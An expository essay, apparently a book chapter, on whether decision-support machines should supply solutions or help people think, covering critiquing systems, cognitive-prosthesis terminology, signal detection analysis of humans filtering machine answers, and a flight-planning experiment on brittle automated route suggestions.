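| What an action requires beforehand | Is the altitude we want open to eastbound traffic? |
| What the person must deal with afterwards | If we arrive late, what else do we have to arrange? |

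The pilot can't answer any of these questions from the orange route alone. A machine able to produce that route may contain much of the knowledge needed, so the missing part could be a way for the pilot to ask for it.

### Machines that criticise a plan

One of the two designs Woods proposed was critiquing. The first program called a critiquing system was ATTENDING, which the physician Perry Miller built to comment on anaesthesia plans before surgery. In *ATTENDING* (1983), Miller contrasts the program with systems that in effect try to tell a physician what to do.

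His reasons resemble Woods's double bind. Good anaesthetists work in different ways, and their choices may depend on personal experience or on details of the patient that are hard to program. As Gertner summarises his argument, when a machine presents an answer as the right one, a physician may take it too literally and not evaluate it properly, or he may become frustrated with answers he disagrees with and stop using the machine.

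ATTENDING represented anaesthesia as a hierarchy of decisions, linked to descriptions of the problems that particular illnesses cause. It followed the physician's choices through this hierarchy, assessed their risks and looked for better alternatives. It then wrote a prose commentary, which also confirmed the decisions it found acceptable. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) made discussing risks and the trade-offs between them central to the method, and claimed that it had potential social, medical and legal advantages.

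Langlotz and Shortliffe turned ONCOCIN, the chemotherapy system, into a critic for a more practical reason. Its users disliked having to justify every override of its plan. Gertner explains that the new version still worked out its own treatment plan but withheld it until the physician had entered his. It then compared the two step by step and listed the significant differences. The physician could select any difference to see the rule behind it, then ask about the facts that supported the rule.

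The two programs would respond differently to a pilot's plan to fly a southern route. A critic like ATTENDING might approve the altitude, warn that the route leaves little fuel for a delay, and suggest going north, with a note on the risks there. A critic like ONCOCIN would already have computed its own northern route. It would list the differences in distance and fuel between the two routes, and the pilot could ask for the reasoning behind either difference.

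A pilot's plan for the storm is also harder to critique than an anaesthetist's plan. An anaesthetist's choice of breathing tube has little to do with his choice of drug, so a program can assess each separately. A pilot's route, altitude and fuel all affect each other, so the program has to assess the plan as a whole.

A critic also has to identify the purpose of the plan. One pilot in the experiment took a route further south because he suspected the storm would drift that way. A critic that had only the forecast would flag the extra distance as wasteful. For this reason, Gertner gave her own critic, TraumaTIQ, a component that inferred a surgeon's goals from the actions he ordered.

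A critic can be useful without being able to solve the whole problem. JANUS, a kitchen design program, stored building codes, safety standards and some functional preferences, and displayed a message when a design broke one of its rules. It did not need to work out where the stove should go. A storm critic of this type might check only the fuel reserve and the distance from the storm. It would be easier to build and would not interfere with the pilot's preferences, but it would not identify a much better route that he had never considered.

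Users may want more than criticism. *CritiqueCrew* (2026), which describes a tool for interface designers, reports a preliminary study in which designers wanted help fixing problems as well as finding them. The finished tool therefore lets designers preview proposed changes and apply them directly. Designers still make the final decision, but a critic that also supplies repairs does part of what a prosthesis does.

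### Displays that show the structure of the problem

The second design builds the machine's knowledge into what the person sees. Woods described such a display as a "conceptual looking glass" through which the user views his field of work.

An ordinary weather map shows where the storm is now, but the pilot needs to know where it will be when he gets there. A display could show the storm's forecast position at the time the aircraft reaches each point on the route. It could also shade the area the storm might cover if the forecast were wrong, and mark how far the aircraft could fly on its fuel. The display would not recommend a route, so the pilot would have no recommendation to override. As he dragged his route south, he would see it clear the storm, cross the shaded area and approach the limit of his fuel.

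This display would help with all three of Woods's weak points. The south stays visible while the pilot considers the north, he can test a what-if by moving a line, and the important data appear together. But the display depends on the designer's understanding of the problem. If the designer had left out the shading, the storm's sharp edge would make the forecast look more certain than it was, and no message would warn the pilot. A critic can at least point out a danger on the map that the pilot has missed.

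In 1985, Woods reported only that researchers were beginning to develop both kinds of system. His article gives good reasons to expect them to work, but it reports no trial comparing either kind with a machine that supplies solutions.

### Time, skill and better answers left unused

Helping people think takes longer than giving them an answer, and early critiquing systems added to the delay. Physicians using ONCOCIN had to extract its critique item by item, which Gertner considered awkward and slow. She thought this might be acceptable before chemotherapy but not while a patient was bleeding.

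Her remedy was to limit the critic's comments. In her example, a young surgeon treating a patient with a gunshot wound in the abdomen orders a CT scan to find the bleeding. A senior colleague interrupts to say that an X-ray would give the same information faster, and that the surgeon should X-ray the chest too in case the bullet travelled upwards. She wanted TraumaTIQ to intervene in the same way, commenting only on significant problems and leaving out anything the surgeon already knew. This is feasible in a hospital because staff often need time to carry out an order, and the surgeon can cancel it in the meantime.

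A solution from the machine also saves less time than it seems to if the user checks it by working out his own. It does save time when he can check it faster than he could solve the problem, or when he doesn't check it at all.

A more serious difficulty is that these aids assume the person is competent. To use a critic, a person must have a plan, and to use a display, he must know what to look for. The medical student in the MYCIN trial wrote only one prescription that most evaluators accepted, and might have had a long and discouraging critique to read. Critiquing can still help learners, however. Miller reported in *Medical Plan-Analysis* that ATTENDING was in experimental use for teaching anaesthesia residents, who know enough to propose a plan and can learn from its faults. For someone who cannot propose a plan, there is still a good argument for supplying a solution or referring the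 case to a specialist.

The hardest objection is that an instrument may withhold a better answer than the person's own. Gertner's project faced this objection because TraumAID, the system behind TraumaTIQ, produced complete plans for treating injured patients. When expert judges compared these plans with the care that 97 patients had received, they rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and TraumAID's plans unacceptable in four. These results raise the question of why surgeons should not simply be given the plan.

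Gertner replies that physicians will not give up their own judgement to follow a computer, and that they need its recommendations only when that judgement is flawed. She argues that a busy surgeon given the whole plan must search it for the few points where it differs from his own. A critiquing program can use everything the planner knows and raise only those points, so the surgeon can still benefit from the planner's better answer.

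That reply is convincing as long as the critic detects the points that matter. In her doctoral thesis, *Critiquing*, Gertner (1996) compared TraumaTIQ's comments on the 97 cases with those of three trauma experts. The program made about 70 percent of the comments on which at least two experts agreed, and 48 percent of those made by only one. A surgeon who knew that the program commented only on significant problems could easily have taken the lack of a comment on the other 30 percent of agreed faults for approval.

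## Other meanings of prosthesis, and doubts about the contrast

In Woods's tradition, calling a machine a prosthesis is a criticism. Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition have used the same word for a machine that makes a capable person more capable, so someone reading both literatures can easily mistake praise for criticism.

Part of this difference is only verbal. But some writers doubt that tools extend human abilities at all, and if they are right, the definition of an instrument needs revising too.

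### Glasses for the mind

Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015) argue in *Cognitive Orthoses* that AI researchers went wrong by trying to imitate people. They compare these researchers to early inventors who assumed that flying required feathers and flapping. The Wright brothers also watched birds, but they studied lift and stability. Ford, Hayes and colleagues think applied AI should produce devices that "amplify and extend our cognitive abilities".

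Their model is a pair of glasses, which helps a person see but "would never pass a Turing test for being an eye". They also object to judging AI systems by comparison with human performance, which they say is like complaining that aircraft do not land in trees. The MYCIN trial made this kind of comparison, and Woods similarly objected to judging a decision aid by the machine's accuracy alone.

Ford and colleagues explain in a note that an orthosis helps correct or amplify an ability a person has, while a prosthesis replaces one that is missing. Their institute has not always made this distinction. Bradshaw (2013), in *From knowledge science to symbiosis science*, called glasses a sort of visual prosthesis, but two years later Ford and colleagues classed them as orthoses. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum used the term differently in a 1976 book, which Petrick summarises in a note in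 *The Computer as Prosthesis*. He contrasted prosthetic machines, which extend the body, with autonomous machines, which run by themselves on some model of the world, and he put the computer in the autonomous group.

| Term | Meaning | Nearest term in Woods's tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive orthosis (Ford and colleagues) | Corrects or amplifies an ability the person has | Instrument |
| Cognitive prosthesis, broad sense (Bradshaw) | Extends the person's capacities | Instrument |
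| Cognitive prosthesis, narrow sense (Ford and colleagues) | Replaces an ability the person lacks | Prosthesis, if the machine also takes over the problem |
| Prosthetic machine (Weizenbaum) | Extends the body | Instrument |
| Autonomous machine (Weizenbaum) | Runs by itself on a model of the world | Prosthesis, if it hands its solution to a person |

The people behind these vocabularies worked together. Hoffman and Woods published *Toward a Theory of Complex and Cognitive Systems* (2005) in a magazine department that Hoffman edited with Hayes and Ford. Bradshaw reprints a table from a 2002 article by Ford, Woods and others that lists what people and machines need from each other. For example, machines are poor at detecting changes in context and need people to keep them aligned with it, while people build machines to help them stay informed of events. Nothing in the table conflicts with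 Woods's 1985 argument.

One difference remains after translation. Ford and colleagues' note sorts devices by whether the person has the ability in question, while Woods sorted them by who solves the problem, so the two tests can give different results. A person who cannot do long division might use a calculator to compare two mortgages. The calculator replaces a missing ability, so it is a prosthesis in the narrow sense, but the person still chooses the mortgage. Conversely, an experienced cancer specialist might receive a treatment plan from ONCOCIN that she could have written herself, so the machine replaces an ability she has. The note has no term for this case, which is the one that worried Woods most.

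### What real prostheses are like

Petrick, a historian of computing, suggests that the metaphor may have begun with a 1978 paper by Papert and Weir on computers for disabled people. Later writers applied it to computer users in general. She finds that they usually left it unexplained, wrote as if a prosthesis fitted perfectly, and rarely discussed anyone who wore one.

Real prostheses fit imperfectly, and making them fit takes work. One of Petrick's cases is the Unicorn Keyboard, which Steve Gensler invented in 1979 for a friend with cerebral palsy. It had 128 programmable switches under a replaceable overlay. Shoshana Brand, who had cerebral palsy and impaired vision, began using one at about age five. At first the whole surface acted as a single key that played music. Her parents divided it into smaller and smaller keys as her skill grew, until she had nearly a full keyboard.

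A design that helps one person can shut out another. Mike Matvy, a psychologist whose learning disabilities affected his reading and writing, worked quickly on an Apple Macintosh because its menus and pictures required little reading. Blind people had managed well with text-based computers, but software that could reliably read graphical screens aloud did not arrive until the late 1990s. Similarly, whether a weather display "extends the pilot's perception" depends on the pilot, and a display that relies on telling red from green will not work for some pilots. Ford and colleagues accept the general point. They hold that goodness of fit affects performance more than any other characteristic, and that some devices must fit the individual as well as the species.

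These cases also make "prosthesis" look like an odd name for a machine that takes over a problem. An artificial leg does not choose where its wearer walks. The Unicorn Keyboard left Brand in control of what happened, and her parents adjusted it so that she could do more. Petrick worries that the word implies something is wrong with the user. Writers in Woods's tradition can accept that implication, since they use the word to criticise designers who assume the user is deficient, but their criticism relies on an unflattering picture of people who wear prostheses.

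### When the tool changes the aim

In *The computer as prosthesis* (2000), the linguist Jacob Mey raises a different objection, which applies to instruments too. His main example is the leaf-blower. A gardener with a rake gathers leaves into a pile, perhaps for compost, and stops when the lawn is reasonably clear. A gardener with a leaf-blower sends them away from himself, forgets the compost, and comes to expect a lawn as clean as a vacuumed carpet. The tool has helped him reach his aim but has also changed that aim, and he now needs the tool to meet the new one.

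Mey thinks something similar happens with computers. People who wanted to understand a problem come to accept a solution instead, because their programs lead them to ask "how to" but not "why". A word processor makes a draft look like a finished article, and readers may judge it as one. Authors who know that a search engine will index their work may drop metaphors that could confuse it.

This matters for the idea of an instrument because staying in charge of a problem includes deciding what counts as a good solution. A pilot who used the sketching tool every day might gradually plan around the fuel and arrival times it calculated and think less about what it left out, such as the chance that the forecast was wrong. Using the tool would then have narrowed the problem he was solving, even though no machine had overruled him.

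Mey argues from examples and measures nothing, so he shows that tools can change people's aims but not how often they do. One pilot, for instance, distrusted the forecast and shifted his route despite the sketching tool's figures.

Mey also asks what a computer augments. A mechanic can add a part to a car's brakes because the brakes already exist in a basic form, but he argues that human abilities have no such form because people develop them through training and culture. He adds that the metaphor encourages designers to improve one ability of one person at a time. He cites Kaptelinin and Kuutti's warning that a decision-making tool that succeeds in the United States may not suit Japan, where people make decisions differently.

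### Hutchins on amplification

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied navigation on ships, rejected the idea of amplification. McCarty (2019), in *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*, quotes the central passage from Hutchins's 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*. Hutchins agrees that people with tools can do things they could not do without them. The tool seems to have amplified an ability if one looks only at the results, but examining how the person does the work shows that no single ability has become stronger. The person faces a different problem and solves it with different abilities, or with the same ones arranged differently.

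Hutchins uses memory as his example in the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Artifacts*. Someone who writes a shopping list and reads it in the shop has replaced remembering with writing and reading, without improving his memory. Hutchins credits this argument to a 1980 paper by Cole and Griffin.

His analysis of the calculator is more detailed, and numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in 6 minutes, and the navigator wants its speed in knots, which are nautical miles per hour. With a calculator, she has to:

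1. remember that distance equals speed multiplied by time;
2. rearrange this, so that speed equals distance divided by time;
3. match her figures to the terms, which here means turning 6 minutes into 0.1 hours;
4. find and press the keys for 1.5 divided by 0.1, and read off 15.

Now suppose she has a printed chart with three scales, for distance in miles, time in minutes and speed in knots. She lays a ruler across the distance and time values and reads the speed where the ruler crosses the third scale. This takes a steady hand and good eyesight but no algebra, and neither tool has made her better at division.

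The likely mistakes change as well. If she forgets to convert the minutes, the calculator shows 0.25, and she will notice the error only if she knows roughly how fast the ship is moving. She cannot make that mistake with the chart, but she might misplace the ruler and read 14.

The objection is convincing for the calculator and for most decision aids. It is weaker for glasses, which sharpen the image but leave the wearer reading much as before. Glasses are therefore an appealing but misleading model for decision aids. Bradshaw's other example, a steam shovel as a "muscular prosthesis", is closer to a typical decision aid, because the driver moves far more earth than he could with a spade but does so by working levers.

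"Extension" can still describe what a person achieves with a tool. Levinson (2023) continues to call slide rules, abacuses and computers devices that amplify the mind, but also suggests that a culture's tools give people a new form of cognition that is "not wholly in the head". This is compatible with Hutchins, who located expertise in the person and the technology working together. Hutchins's objection therefore weakens the claim that an instrument strengthens the user's reasoning, but supports Woods's choice of the joint system as the thing to design and test.

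### The calculator and the storm again

The calculator also creates a problem for Woods's contrast. The navigator types in the data, the calculator returns a complete answer, and she accepts or rejects it. She is a data gatherer and a solution filter, yet hardly anyone would complain that the calculator has taken over her job.

One reason is that a calculator almost never divides wrongly, so she has little to filter except her own typing errors. The other is that division is a small step in a problem she still controls. She decided that she needed the speed and will decide what to do about it. The calculator is a prosthesis for division and an instrument for navigation. Similarly, the orange route is a solution for the pilot who has to fly it, but it may be just one useful figure for an airline manager working out how many flights will arrive late. Whether a machine is a prosthesis or an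 instrument therefore depends on the problem one has in mind.

In the storm case, a pilot without any computer would have to estimate when he would reach each point, where the storm would be by then, and how much fuel he would have left. With a display that shows the storm's forecast position along the route, he can replace much of this arithmetic by looking at whether the route crosses the storm. Hutchins describes a similar shortcut among airline pilots, who can spot a deviation of five knots from their target speed by looking at the airspeed indicator in a particular way, without calculating. The indicator's designers had not intended this use, so a designer's idea of how person and device will divide the work does not fully determine what people do with the device.

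The orange route also changes the pilot's task, so Hutchins's objection applies to both aids and is not by itself a reason to prefer either. The aids differ in how much of the work they leave to the pilot. Hutchins expects people to become good at the skills a tool makes them use often, while the skills it displaces may weaken. An instrument also displaces skills, such as working out the fuel by hand, and its designer has to choose which ones the person can do without.

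### Three kinds of aid

*Paradigms for Intelligent Interface Design* (Roth, Malin and Schreckenghost, 1997) divides intelligent interfaces into three groups: cognitive tools, members of a cooperative system, and representational aids. The sketching tool is a cognitive tool, since the pilot uses it to build his own route. A map that shows where the storm will be when the aircraft arrives is a representational aid. A program that discusses the pilot's plan with him is a member of a cooperative system.

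Woods's two proposals of 1985 fall into different groups here, because a critiquing program takes part in a conversation, while a "conceptual looking glass" changes what the person sees. Calling both instruments hides a practical difference. The designer of a critiquing program has to decide when to interrupt and what to leave unsaid, whereas the designer of a display has to decide what to draw.

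The cooperative group is the hardest to fit into a two-way contrast, because a good colleague sometimes does part of the work and sometimes proposes an answer. Bradshaw wants machines that act as teammates "rather than sophisticated tools", and he suggests that little is more troublesome in fast-moving joint work than a colleague who performs tasks perfectly well alone but cannot coordinate with anyone. Norman's silent autopilot had this fault. Bradshaw accepts full autonomy for a distant spacecraft, since signals from Earth may arrive too late to deal with an urgent problem. For crewed spacecraft, he describes a prototype of a softball-sized flying robot that would help astronauts monitor the air and maintain equipment. The robot would be more than an instrument because it would do real work on its own, but it would work alongside competent people rather than replace them.

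The three groups describe the form of the help, however, so they do not replace Woods's contrast. In each group, a designer still has to decide how much of the problem to leave to the person. A cooperative program could give the pilot a finished route or only comment on the one he planned. A display could show only the weather, or it could show one recommended route so prominently that the pilot looks at nothing else.

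That decision is the part of the contrast that holds up. For a given aid and problem, we can ask who decides what a good solution would be, who thinks of the alternatives, and whether the person receives an answer to check or evidence to use. The answers distinguish the orange route from the sketching tool without assuming that either strengthens the pilot's mind, and the same product can be a prosthesis for some tasks and an instrument for others. They do not show which division of work is better. Whether it is better for a machine to supply solutions depends first on whether people can recognise a wrong one.

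## Whether people can tell wrong machine solutions from right ones

When Woods described the solution filter in 1985, he noted that researchers knew very little about how well people do this job. He wanted to know how much expertise it takes to recognise a wrong answer, whether explanations help, and what clues people can use. He suggested two clues. An answer may look odd for that type of problem, as a route that doubles back on itself would to any pilot. Or the user may know from experience that the machine usually fails in this situation.

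In the invented examples, a person filtering a machine's solutions turned its 90 correct answers into 96 or 85, depending only on how well the person told good solutions from bad. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure that ability and work out how much of it a person needs.

### Filtering as signal detection

Psychologists have long used this theory to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. On each trial there is a tone or there isn't, and the listener answers yes or no. To judge his hearing, one has to know how often he answers yes when there is no tone as well as how many tones he catches, because a listener who always answers yes never misses a tone.

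Woods applied the same reasoning to machine solutions. The signal is now a wrong solution, and the correct response is to reject it. Here *h* is the share of wrong solutions that the person rejects, and *f* is the share of right solutions that the person rejects. A perfect filter has an *h* of 1 and an *f* of 0. Someone who accepts everything scores 0 on both, and someone who rejects everything scores 1 on both.

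These shares depend on the person's sensitivity, which is his ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They also depend on his response criterion, which is how much evidence he needs before he rejects a solution, given how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, count the theory's independent measures of accuracy and bias as an advantage. The same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two working together.

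One way to picture this is to imagine that every solution gives the user some degree of doubt. Wrong solutions cause more doubt on average, but some wrong ones look fine and some right ones look suspicious. The criterion is the level of doubt at which he rejects. If the doubts about right and wrong solutions form two bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is the distance between their peaks, which psychologists write as *d′*:

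*d′* = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A person who rejects half of the wrong solutions and a tenth of the right ones has a *d′* of 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28.

The same person could behave differently without becoming any better or worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. If he became reluctant to reject solutions, he might reject only 22 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the right ones. If he became suspicious, he might reject 80 percent of the wrong ones and 33 percent of the right ones. His *d′* is 1.28 in all three cases. Fear of blame works in this way. A physician who overrides a machine only when he is more than 90 percent sure has moved his criterion, but his ability to detect errors has not changed.

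Parasuraman and colleagues point out that the theory divides the states of the world into two categories that do not overlap. This works for a tone, which either sounded or didn't, but less well for a treatment or a route, because one acceptable route may be slower than another, and experts may disagree about which is best. Their "fuzzy" version of the theory relaxes this assumption.

### How good a filter has to be

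An illustration with invented numbers shows how much sensitivity a user needs. Suppose that the machine is right with probability *p*. The person rejects a share *h* of its wrong solutions and *f* of its right ones, and whenever he rejects a solution, he replaces it with a correct one with probability *q*. The pair can then reach a correct answer in three ways. The machine is right and the person accepts its solution, or he rejects a right solution but finds another correct one, or he rejects a wrong solution and corrects it:

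joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + *pfq* + (1 − *p*)*hq*

Without a filter, accuracy is simply *p*. The person adds (1 − *p*)*hq* by repairing wrong solutions and loses *pf*(1 − *q*) by spoiling right ones, so filtering helps only if:

*h* / *f* > *p*(1 − *q*) / ((1 − *p*)*q*)

If the machine is right 90 percent of the time and the person's replacements are right 60 percent of the time, the right-hand side is 0.36 divided by 0.06, so the person must be more than six times as likely to reject a wrong solution as a right one. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the person must be more than 66 times as likely.

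| Filter | *h* | *f* | *d′* | Joint accuracy, machine 90% right | Joint accuracy, machine 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | – | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Weak filter | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.28 | 89.4% | 95.3% |
| Weak filter, reluctant to reject | 0.22 | 0.02 | 1.28 | 90.6% | 98.3% |
| Weak filter, quick to reject | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.28 | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| Better filter | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 93.0% | 97.5% |
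| Perfect filter | 1 | 0 | – | 96.0% | 99.6% |

With the 90 percent machine, the weak filter catches half of the errors but still leaves the pair slightly worse off, because right solutions outnumber wrong ones nine to one and the user rejects some of the right ones too. The same person gains a little by rejecting less often. Telling users to be more sceptical would lower the pair's accuracy by more than six points in this example. A larger gain requires better sensitivity, which means giving the user better evidence about each solution.

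With the 99 percent machine, even the better filter makes the pair worse than the machine alone. To beat the machine, a user who caught every error would have to reject fewer than one right solution in 66. This is the strongest argument for removing the person once a machine is very accurate, but it depends on several assumptions.

The formula uses the same *q* for right and wrong machine solutions. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person alone was right in 74 of the 90 cases that the machine got right, and in 6 of the 10 that it got wrong. If he rejected right solutions at random, he would replace 82 percent of them correctly, and filtering would help once *h* exceeded about 2.7 times *f*. But people do not usually reject at random, and often reject a solution because they have worked out a different one. If there is only one correct answer, anyone who rejects a right solution for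 this reason will replace it with a wrong one, and filtering would then help only if *h* exceeded 15 times *f*.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. A wrong final answer might do ten times as much harm in the cases the machine gets wrong, because those may be the unusual and dangerous ones. The required ratio for the 99 percent machine would then fall from 66 to 6.6, and the better filter, which rejects wrong solutions 16 times as often as right ones, would be worth using. But the formula ignores the user's time, and checking a thousand solutions to repair five may be a poor use of a specialist.

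### Two decision makers in series

The filter reacts to a complete solution, but in many workplaces the machine produces something simpler, such as an alarm, and a person decides what it means. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement, which they found in automated factories, aircraft cockpits and power plant control rooms. An automatic monitor compares its inputs with what is normal and decides whether something is wrong. The monitor and the person make decisions in series, and the person's work depends on what the monitor passes on.

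The machine has a sensitivity and a criterion of its own. Suppose an airline's aircraft fly 1,000 stretches of route and meet dangerous turbulence on ten of them. The table gives invented results for one turbulence detector at three criterion settings, with about the same sensitivity at each.

| Setting | Real turbulence detected (of 10) | False alerts (of 990) | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
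| Balanced | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Quick to sound | 10 | 400 | 2% |
| Slow to sound | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Before any alert, the crew knows that the chance of dangerous turbulence is 1 percent. An alert from the balanced detector raises it to 15 percent, which is a good reason to look at the radar. An alert from the quick detector raises it only to about 2 percent. The slow detector's rare alerts are convincing, but its silence is hardly reassuring, because it misses six of the ten dangerous stretches.

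These figures show why Woods warned that bias can spoil the evidence from a sensitive monitor. An engineer who judged the detectors only by how much turbulence they caught would choose the quick one, whose alerts would be the least useful to the crew.

The person's workload makes this worse. If crews have time to investigate only 60 alerts, they can check all 59 from the balanced detector and may find nine real cases. The quick detector gives them 410 alerts, and if they pick 60 at random, they will probably find one or two. Woods concluded from this analysis and a related one by Robinson and Sorkin, also from 1985, that a person working with a machine can do much better or much worse than the machine alone, depending mainly on the machine's criterion together with the user's workload and way of monitoring.

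When a program always produces a solution, the fact that it has produced one is no evidence that the solution is good. The orange route appears on the pilot's screen whether the forecast behind it is firm or doubtful, so he has to judge the route by other evidence, such as the weather map or his own knowledge of storms.

Users can also err in the other direction. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* starts from an earlier finding by Parasuraman and Riley that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help. Its participants made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that gave its own answer and an estimate of how certain that answer was. Such an estimate supplies some of the evidence that the orange route lacks, if the machine is less certain in cases where it is more often wrong.

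### Brittleness

The illustrations so far assume that a machine's errors are scattered evenly over its cases. Real programs are often brittle, which means that they fail, often without warning, on cases that their designers did not foresee or did not fully provide for. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, trace this to four sources:

- The designer cannot anticipate every situation that will arise.
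- The designer deliberately uses a simplified model of the task, to save money or time or because the technology allows nothing better.
- The designer misjudges how the program will behave in some situations.
- The programmers fail to build what the designer intended.

A company can warn its customers about a deliberate simplification, but not about a situation nobody thought of or a fault nobody has found. Smith et al. observe that designers typically rely on a person as the "safety valve", who is supposed to use his expertise to make the final decision.

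Brittleness can make that person's job easier or harder, depending on whether he can recognise the kind of case in which the program tends to fail. Suppose the 99 percent machine gets ten cases wrong in 1,000, and eight of these are among 20 unusual cases. If the weak filter checks everything, the pair gets about 953 right. If he accepts all the ordinary solutions and checks only the 20 unusual ones, the pair gets about 992 right, slightly more than the 990 the machine gets alone. The machine is right on only 60 percent of the unusual cases, so any ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones is enough to help there.

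Woods's second clue is the user's knowledge of where the machine tends to fail. Users need experience with that machine to gain this knowledge, and it helps only if the unusual cases look unusual. A program that misses a complication may produce an answer that looks cleaner than it should.

### A route between two storms

Layton and colleagues tested brittleness directly in their flight-planning experiment. After the Portland flight, each of the 30 pilots worked through three more cases. In one of these, Case 3, the researchers made sure the computer's suggestion was poor by using a realistic weather pattern and a known weakness in the program, which treated the forecast as certain.

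The flight in Case 3 has just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas. It is summer, and thunderstorms are scattered across a large area, some with tops far above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The program searches for a route without turbulence or rain and finds one east of the original. It passes between two large, severe storms and very close to the forecast position of another intense one. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, so the gap between the first two might close. A western route looks worse on the turbulence display but is the better choice.

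Pilots with the automatic version saw the eastern route as soon as the case began. Those with the middle version could get it by asking for a route with no turbulence or rain, but if they allowed a little of each, the program gave them the western one. Pilots with the sketching version had to plan their own route. The table shows how many in each group took the computer's route, or chose the same one without the computer showing it to them.

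| Case | The computer's suggestion | Sketching version (of 10) | Middle version (of 10) | Automatic version (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Good, with favourable winds | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Reasonable, slightly shorter | 5 | 5 | 7 |

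In Case 3, four of ten pilots accepted the poor route when the computer offered it unprompted, while one of the ten using the other version chose it on his own. Layton and colleagues treat this as a serious warning, but the groups are small and they report no significance test for the difference. By an exact test, a gap at least this large would arise about 30 percent of the time if the two versions had the same effect. The differences in Cases 1 and 2 were statistically significant, but the Case 3 result on its own is only plausible and needs repeating.

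The automatic group's choices also give a rough estimate of how well these pilots filtered the machine's suggestions. They rejected the poor suggestion six times out of ten, and the sound suggestions in the other cases four times out of 30, or 13 percent. The first rate is about four and a half times the second, a ratio that would be too low to help in the illustration with the 90 percent machine. But pilots who rejected a sound route lost little, because every route that any pilot chose in those three cases was acceptable. In the terms of the illustration, their *q* was close to 1, and rejecting suggestions cannot make the pair's results worse if the person's replacements are always good.

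Whether the pilots were a useful filter depends on what they are compared with. A program flying by itself would have taken the poor route every time, and the pilots prevented this in six cases out of ten. But among pilots who saw no computer suggestion, nine out of ten avoided the poor route. Seeing the suggestion appears to have made pilots less able to reject it.

### How experienced pilots missed it

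These pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines and 1,800 hours in military aircraft. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between their performance and the amount or type of this experience. All of them were experts, so the result does not mean that a beginner would do as well, but a few thousand more hours of flying seem unlikely to solve the problem.

In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out detailed routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of those with the sketching version and three of those with the middle version. The pilots with the automatic version were looking for alternatives, but they accepted the poor route anyway. This counts against the obvious explanation that they trusted the computer too much, or, in signal detection terms, that their criterion for rejecting its solution was too high.

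One pilot first compared the eastern route the computer suggested with the original one. He then sketched a western route, but rejected it when the display showed moderate turbulence forecast along its last third, and went back to the computer's route. Afterwards he told the researchers that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen. Like him, several other pilots in his group dismissed the western route because of a single fault and accepted the eastern one by default. They showed no sign of having considered what would happen if the forecast were wrong.

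A pilot with the sketching version reached the same poor route unaided. For each leg, he picked the next point that was further from the nearest storm, and so ended up going east without ever comparing the two sides. He too said afterwards that west was clearly preferable. Another pilot with this version went all the way around the storms to the east, which used 24 percent more fuel than a reasonable western route.

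Two pilots could recognise the better route afterwards, so a pilot's sensitivity depends on which evidence he examines and what he compares it with, as well as on his skill. Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" a shallow label. It describes the result, but a designer cannot tell from it what to change.

Their best evidence of the mechanism comes from the Portland flight. At one point north of the storm, a pilot must either turn south-east towards the destination or stay north a little longer. Pilots who sketched their routes had to pick the next leg there, so they zoomed in on the map. They saw that the direct leg passed close to the forecast storm, which made them wonder whether the storm might move further than predicted. Six of the ten chose a more cautious route.

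Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer looked at it on the map of the whole country and judged it fine. The tight turn did not stand out at that scale. These pilots had access to the same weather information as the sketching pilots, but their task did not require them to look closely at the place where it mattered.

The researchers themselves missed this. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertainty, but not that the suggestions would affect the choice of route on the Portland flight. They remark that, as designers, they had behaved like the pilots who used the automatic version. If the people who built the program and wrote the cases could overlook the problem, a pilot with a few minutes to decide will sometimes overlook it too.

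### What the suggestions prevented

On the Oakland flight in Case 2, some pilots chose a worse route when the system did not suggest one. A solid line of storms blocked the way. The southern part looked smaller, which made going south tempting, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind display. Every pilot with the automatic version went north.

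The program easily accounted for the winds, just as MYCIN never omitted a risk factor. Whether its help is worth the errors it induces depends on how often each type of case occurs, which the experiment cannot show because the researchers chose the cases. Suppose that 100 flights in 1,000 resemble Case 2 and one resembles Case 3. If the small groups were typical, automatic suggestions would spare 40 of those 1,000 crews an eight-minute delay, but would also send one additional aircraft between two growing storms in about every 3,300 flights. To decide, an airline would need to know how dangerous that is, which an average score for route quality would not show.

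In Case 4 it was not even clear which answer was right. A storm near Dallas was moving slowly north-east. The northern route was three minutes shorter and needed about 2 percent less fuel, but the southern one was safer if the storm grew. A third of the pilots thought the extra security was worth the added time and fuel. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right, so counting a southern route as a mistaken rejection of the computer's advice would be arbitrary. To filter the computer's advice well in such a case, a pilot needs to know his own priorities as well as the facts.

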